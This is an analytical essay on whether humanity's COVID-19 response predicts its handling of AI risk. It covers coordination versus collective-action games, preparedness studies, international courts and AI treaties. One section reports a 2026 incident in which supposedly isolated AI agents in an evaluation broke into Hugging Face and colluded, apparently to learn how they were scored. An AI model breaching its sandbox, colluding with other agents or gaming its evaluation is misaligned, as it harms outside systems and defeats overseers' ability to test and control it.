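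The pattern is real, but people had good reasons for some of these revisions. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory did show that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. More importantly, people can agree that something is dangerous without agreeing that it is intelligent. The coronavirus was dangerous without being intelligent. Corrêa and de Oliveira come close to this point when they quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim. They point out that a submarine can fire missiles either way. Governments could therefore regulate AI by what it can do, without first agreeing on what counts as intelligence.

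Barnett thought consensus would come more easily with AI than with COVID-19, because AI would be doing a large share of the world's work before it became dangerous, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna replied that people might see those effects without expecting much more powerful systems to follow. If every home had a robot, some owners would worry more about AI, while others would point out that their own robot had never tried to take over the world. She expected concern to grow steadily but broad consensus to come late.

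### The Philippines

Boyles, Dacela and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Singularity*, used Krakovna's three failures to assess how ready the Philippines was for a singularity, and found all three there. The government had trouble buying supplies and services after Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, and again when it needed protective equipment and vaccines for COVID-19. It first restricted travel from Wuhan on 31 January 2020, ten days after the arrival of the man who became the country's first COVID-19 death. President Rodrigo Duterte played down the disease, and politicians later argued over who should buy vaccines.

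Boyles and colleagues also looked at disasters other than the pandemic. Planners had warned of catastrophic flooding in Manila since the 1970s and proposed a spillway, but nobody built it, and a tropical storm flooded the city in 2009. A pattern across several disasters is better evidence of weak institutions than the pandemic alone. But Boyles and colleagues chose examples of failure, set no standard for success and compared the Philippines with no other country, so almost any government might have failed their test. They call their work a preliminary assessment. Most of what they found concerns procurement and bureaucracy within one state, which fits Krakovna's diagnosis better than Corrêa and de Oliveira's.

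### A warning from AI itself

By 2026, AI incidents had given warnings comparable to the outbreaks before COVID-19. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had worked together on the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

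People recognised this warning much faster than many governments recognised COVID-19. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot", and within weeks outsiders could read how it had happened. But recognising a warning doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, and an investigation of one company's failure doesn't by itself set rules for how other developers run such tests.

It is too early to say whether developers and governments have learned the right lesson, and the response to SARS is a reason for caution. Governments agreed new International Health Regulations in 2005, only two years after the epidemic. Yet the Independent Panel concluded that these regulations held back rapid action in 2020, partly because their procedures for checking and confirming reports were slow.

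### How much one pandemic can predict

Corrêa and de Oliveira call their evidence weak, and a calculation with invented numbers shows what that could mean. Suppose someone thinks governments are equally likely to be generally good or generally bad at handling slow global dangers, and that a failure like that of 2020 has an 80% chance of happening if they are bad at it and a 40% chance, through bad luck, if they are good at it. After 2020, this person should raise the probability that governments are bad at it from 50% to 67%. A change of that size seems about right for a single case. Krakovna said that the response to COVID-19 had only slightly changed her own view of AI risk.

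Even that may be too much, because similar predictions failed during the pandemic. Before 2020, experts had scored countries on their readiness for epidemics, and one index ranked the United States first. The Independent Panel found that none of these rankings predicted how well countries did against COVID-19, because they took too little account of political leadership, public trust and the ability to adapt. If scores designed for epidemics couldn't predict how countries would handle one, their handling of COVID-19 is a shaky guide to how they would handle AI. Still, leadership, trust and adaptability would matter in an AI crisis too, so the pandemic may be better evidence of which governments would cope than of whether the world would.

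One can also read the same record optimistically. Shah said in the discussion that humanity had cut deaths from COVID-19 to a fraction of what they could have been, so someone who extrapolated from the pandemic should expect people to prevent the worst effects of AI too. He did not accept this reasoning himself, but offered it as an answer to those who extrapolate only from the failures. Vaccines later strengthened his point. They had averted about 20 million deaths by the end of 2021, according to an estimate in *COVID and Gender*. By comparison, *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025) estimates that COVID-19 killed 18 million people between 2019 and 2023.

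But people saved those lives after the virus had spread around the world, by improving their methods from one wave to the next. They could do so because governments, laboratories and hospitals kept working through the pandemic. An AI catastrophe from which humanity could not recover would leave no later chance to improve. Careful countries also kept many of their own people alive in 2020 while others did badly, but they might not be able to protect themselves from a dangerous AI system built elsewhere.

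## Was it a coordination problem, and what do the authors propose?

Corrêa and de Oliveira call all three of Krakovna's failures coordination problems, but governments fail to deal with a common danger for different reasons. They may not trust each other to act, they may gain by leaving the work to others, or they may neglect a measure that would have benefited them whatever anyone else did. A small example shows why these failures need different remedies.

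### Careful or fast

Suppose two countries are developing AI, and each can be careful or fast. If both are careful, each gets 4 points. If both are fast, each gets 2. A careful country facing a fast one gets 0, because caution slows it down and it still suffers from the other's haste. The kind of problem they have depends on what the fast country gets when the other is careful.

| Your choice | The other is careful | The other is fast |
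|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Fast | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If the fast country gets 3, the two have a coordination problem. Each prefers to be careful if the other is, since 4 is more than 3, but neither wants to be careful alone. Being careful is the better choice for a country that thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be careful, so a treaty could work without penalties if it gave each side good reason to expect that of the other.

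If a country that is fast while its rival is cautious gets 5 points, the two countries have a collective-action problem. Each scores higher by being fast whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 points when they could have had 4. Trust doesn't help, because a country that is sure of its rival's caution still gains by being fast. They need enforcement. A penalty of more than 2 points for being fast would make caution the best choice whatever the other country does. A penalty of between 1 and 2 points would leave them with a coordination problem, which trust could solve.

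Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can also enforce caution themselves. Each can be careful until the other is fast, and then be fast in every later round. With these payoffs, the threat works if there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round after each one. A slow takeoff might offer many rounds, provided that each country could see what the other was doing. But the threat would fail if the first country to build AGI could use it to dominate the world, because the winner would not face another round.

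Goodwill would solve the collective-action problem but not the coordination problem. If both countries cared only about their combined score, caution in the collective-action problem would raise the total whatever the other country did. In the coordination problem, if both are fast, a country that switched to caution alone would cut the total from 4 to 3. *Individual Altruism Cannot Overcome Congestion Effects in a Global Pandemic Game* (2021) describes a simple model of a pandemic with a similar result, in which altruists who don't coordinate can do as badly as selfish people, or worse.

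A country can also harm itself when there is no coordination problem. If a stock of masks costs 1 point and saves 3 in the next epidemic, it is worth buying regardless of what other countries do. A government that doesn't buy it needs better planning or a protected budget, and a treaty would help only as a reminder of the country's own interests.

Writers who group such cases together risk recommending the wrong solution. *The Tragedy of Productivity* uses the same five conditions to describe both bank runs and overused commons. Yet deposit insurance can prevent a run at little cost, because savers who know their money is safe have no reason to rush to the bank, whereas someone has to keep policing a commons.

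With AI, much depends on how dangerous competitors think it is for them to rush. A government that expects to win safely sees a payoff of 5 from rushing, while one that fears losing control of its own system may see 3 or less. Evidence of danger could therefore turn a collective-action problem into a coordination problem. This is a better reason to seek scientific agreement on AI risk than any Corrêa and de Oliveira give. Vinge's pessimism amounts to claiming that the payoff would stay at 5 even for terrified governments.

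### Sorting the failures of 2020

The empty mask stockpiles were mostly national failures, since each country would have gained by filling its own. But once masks ran short, each government gained by keeping its supplies at home, so the export restrictions that spring were a collective-action problem.

Reporting an outbreak is also a coordination problem. The country that gives the warning risks losing trade and tourism, while other countries benefit. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. A health ministry that expects this treatment has a reason to wait for more evidence before reporting an outbreak.

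Vaccines are the clearest case of a coordination problem. Every rich government gained by buying doses for its own people first, even if the world would have done better by protecting the most vulnerable everywhere. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022.

Coordination problems in the strict sense were rarer and easier to solve. For example, countries reopening their borders do best if they all recognise the same tests and vaccine certificates, and the European Union introduced a common certificate in July 2021.

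Corrêa and de Oliveira's examples of neglected precautions, such as stocks of masks and testing kits, are therefore among the weakest evidence for their diagnosis of a coordination problem. The best evidence, the unequal distribution of vaccines, mostly came after they had finished the paper. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes the claim more carefully, saying that the world struggles to prepare for pandemics "in part due to cooperation problems".

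### Preparedness and trust

If the main problem was global, differences between countries might not have mattered much. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. The researchers estimated how many people had caught the virus and what share of them had died, adjusting for conditions that governments could not quickly change, such as age structure and altitude. They then looked for links between these estimates and 12 measures of preparedness, as well as various social and political conditions.

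Like the Independent Panel, Bollyky and colleagues found that preparedness scores did not predict how well countries did, but they also found a link between trust and lower infection rates. If the link was causal, bringing every country up to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%. Doing the same for trust in other people would have cut them by about 40% (uncertainty range 24% to 51%). They stress that they did not design the study to find causes. Low trust in other people also tends to go with inequality and corruption, which may themselves have raised infection rates.

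The finding about trust fits the example above. People are more willing to wear a mask or stay at home if they expect their neighbours to do the same, so part of the problem in 2020 was coordination *within* countries. The study also casts doubt on the pessimistic account of the Philippines by Boyles and colleagues. Bollyky and colleagues list the country among those that scored low on preparedness and still kept their adjusted rates of infection and death low.

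Other researchers give preparedness more credit. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues argue that well-prepared countries looked bad partly because they counted more of their cases. Official figures included about 28% of infections in high-income countries but less than 1% in sub-Saharan Africa. Using estimates of all infections, the researchers found that a 10% higher score on the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of countries' readiness for epidemics, was associated with a 13.5% lower infection rate 100 days after a country's first case. One of them worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

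Incomplete counting can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bollyky and colleagues also used estimates of all infections, from the same institute. The two groups adjusted for different things, and Ledesma and colleagues looked only at the first 300 days. Preparation may have given countries more time without determining how they fared over nearly two years.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, suggest another explanation, which is that the index may largely measure how rich and well run a country is. Across 59 countries, those with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when the researchers looked at advanced and emerging economies separately.

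None of these studies can show how much the world would have gained from better coordination, because they compare countries that all went through the same pandemic under the same poor global cooperation. They do show that countries fared very differently under those shared conditions, and that domestic trust may have had a lot to do with it, so poor global coordination is at best half of the diagnosis.

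### What the companion paper proposes

Corrêa and de Oliveira (2021), in *Good AI for the Present of Humanity*, go well beyond the two general lessons of the Singularity paper. They first argue that voluntary ethics is weak. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave software developers and students a professional code of ethics and found no evidence that it influenced their decisions. They also cite a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines, none of which was connected with organisations in South America, Africa or the Middle East. They want binding regulation in which the people who live with AI have a say.

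Their plan has these main parts:

- **A treaty.** Many countries would sign it, including the United States, China and the European Union. It would end what they consider a wasteful race and align the AI industry with the interests of society.
- **Prosecution.** An impartial international body, for instance the International Criminal Court or the International Court of Justice, could try companies from the signatory countries for crimes against humanity. The crimes would include the use of autonomous weapons against people and making work insecure on a massive scale.
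- **Open source.** Companies would cooperate on AI, and open-source projects would be the default.
- **Local goals.** Each society would define its own social good, and international agencies would protect its right to do so.
- **Augmented democracy.** AI would help citizens take part directly in many more decisions than they could otherwise follow.

Corrêa and de Oliveira leave the details of the treaty to "a democratic process of international deliberation", because they don't think two authors should settle them. This fits their democratic principles, but it omits nearly everything we would need to judge whether the treaty could work. Solving a collective-action problem requires somebody to detect and penalize cheating, and the only penalty they specify is prosecution.

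### Could the courts do it?

Neither court the authors name can try a company. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, allows it to try only individual people. France proposed including companies during the 1998 negotiations, but governments could not agree. Adding them now would require ratification by seven-eighths of the member states. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states and has no criminal jurisdiction.

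The great powers are also largely beyond the reach of international courts. Neither the United States nor China is a member of the International Criminal Court. All European Union countries joined, although Hungary gave notice in 2025 that it would leave. The International Court of Justice covers every member of the United Nations, but it can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent.

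A more modest version could work. The International Criminal Court can try individuals from non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory, so an American executive could in principle face charges over a crime in Brazil. The prosecutor would have to show a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Some uses of autonomous weapons might meet that standard, but insecure work almost certainly would not. The AI treaty could also include a clause, like the one in the Genocide Convention, that lets one state sue another before the International Court of Justice, for example for failing to control its companies.

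National courts already have the power that Corrêa and de Oliveira want to create. They can't represent the whole world, but they can order a company to pay or to stop. In November 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that California was suing OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### Open source, and which harms come first

An open-source default would have advantages. Countries without large AI companies could use and adapt the best systems, and outsiders could inspect them. Corrêa and de Oliveira fear that the Global South will otherwise depend on the goodwill of richer governments.

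But in the Singularity paper Corrêa and de Oliveira warn that people could use language models for disinformation, phishing and academic fraud. As an example of what a hostile AI might do, they cite the 2017 WannaCry attack, which hit computers in more than 99 countries and disrupted public health services. WannaCry spread with the help of a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had published a month earlier. Nobody could take the tool back once it was public, and the same is true of a powerful AI model. The companion paper doesn't discuss this danger. It could keep most of the benefits of openness by making openness the rule for weaker systems and requiring tests before anyone released a stronger one.

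The two papers also focus on different dangers. In the Singularity paper, the great danger is extinction. In the companion paper, Corrêa and de Oliveira say they don't want to belittle work on aligning advanced AI, but they ask "what about present humanity?" and turn to unemployment, badly paid data labelling and police use of facial recognition. They report that 90.5% of the people arrested with the help of facial recognition in Brazil in 2019 were black.

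One can care about present harms and extinction, and both papers quote the same passage by the literary scholar Robert Tally on exposing the root causes of society's ills. But remedies for present harms may not work for extinction. The threat of prosecution can deter a company from exploiting workers, but prosecution comes after the crime, and after an existential catastrophe there might be no court left. Local goals have a similar limit. Brazilians can reasonably decide how quickly driverless cars should replace the country's drivers, since they will live with the result, but if one country allows the reckless development of AGI, everyone else shares the risk.

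Augmented democracy faces a more practical difficulty. Corrêa and de Oliveira use examples from Madrid and Chile to argue that people's mental capacity, rather than the means to vote, now limits direct democracy. An AI system that predicts or represents people's preferences might overcome this limit, but its developers would probably belong to the industry that citizens were trying to regulate. Better democracy at home also wouldn't remove a conflict between countries, because voters might choose speed for the same reasons their governments do.

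In his later solo work *A decolonial critical theory of artificial intelligence* (2024), de Oliveira links AI governance to equality and to the moral alignment of AI. He suggests that norms could be based on interpretation and fair procedures instead of being derived from nature or from moral truths independent of nature. This view is closer to the companion paper, which relies on deliberation, than to the Singularity paper.

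### The pandemic treaty

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted by consensus on 20 May 2025, offers a test of what the authors hoped for. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against it, and 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland, Russia and Iran, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The United States had already announced that it was leaving WHO.

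The agreement is not yet in force. According to The Irish Times' *More than 120 countries back treaty to share vaccines in pandemics* (2025), countries can't sign it until they settle an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products made from them, and it then needs 60 ratifications. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and extended it by a year. In November they reaffirmed that they would finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

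The dispute is a collective-action problem much like the one over vaccines. Drug companies need samples and genetic data from the countries where a disease appears, and those countries want vaccines in return. Each side worries that the other will take its share and not deliver. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an African proposal under which countries or regions would keep control of the samples and data, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO to get access. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that developing countries want such contracts to be legally binding and signed at the time of access.

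An AI treaty would probably be harder to negotiate. In the pandemic talks, poorer countries have something drug companies need. They have less to bargain with in AI, although developers do want their data, workers and customers. If governments need more than seven years from the start of a pandemic to finish a pandemic treaty, they may not finish an AI treaty during a takeoff that lasts only a few years.

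### AI governance and the calls to slow down

Governments have talked about AI a good deal since 2021. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The signatories included the United States and China, but the declaration was not binding. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

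The United Nations decided in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can impose rules. A month later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI in 2024, but China has not signed it, and the convention exempts national security. Corrêa and de Oliveira called for a treaty between the three powers, which still doesn't exist.

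By 2026, some of the strongest calls for restraint came from inside the industry. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In November, Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

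We can't tell which kind of problem rival companies have from their public support for a binding rule. In both versions of the example, each player prefers everyone being careful to everyone being fast, so each could sincerely support such a rule. But if trust were enough, the companies could agree to slow down together, competition law permitting. Amodei's request for legislation suggests that he sees a collective-action problem.

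In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Testing requirements could burden small rivals more, but the waiting period would mostly delay the leaders, because they have the strongest models. Other critics want much stricter limits than Amodei does. According to Claims Journal, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five companies in November to block further development of the most advanced models.

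The more serious difficulty is that a national law can stop a race between companies under the same government, but not a race between governments. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would have to let each government check what the others were building. Until governments can do that, they have little reason to trust a rival's promise to be careful, and nobody can reliably punish a country that breaks its promise.
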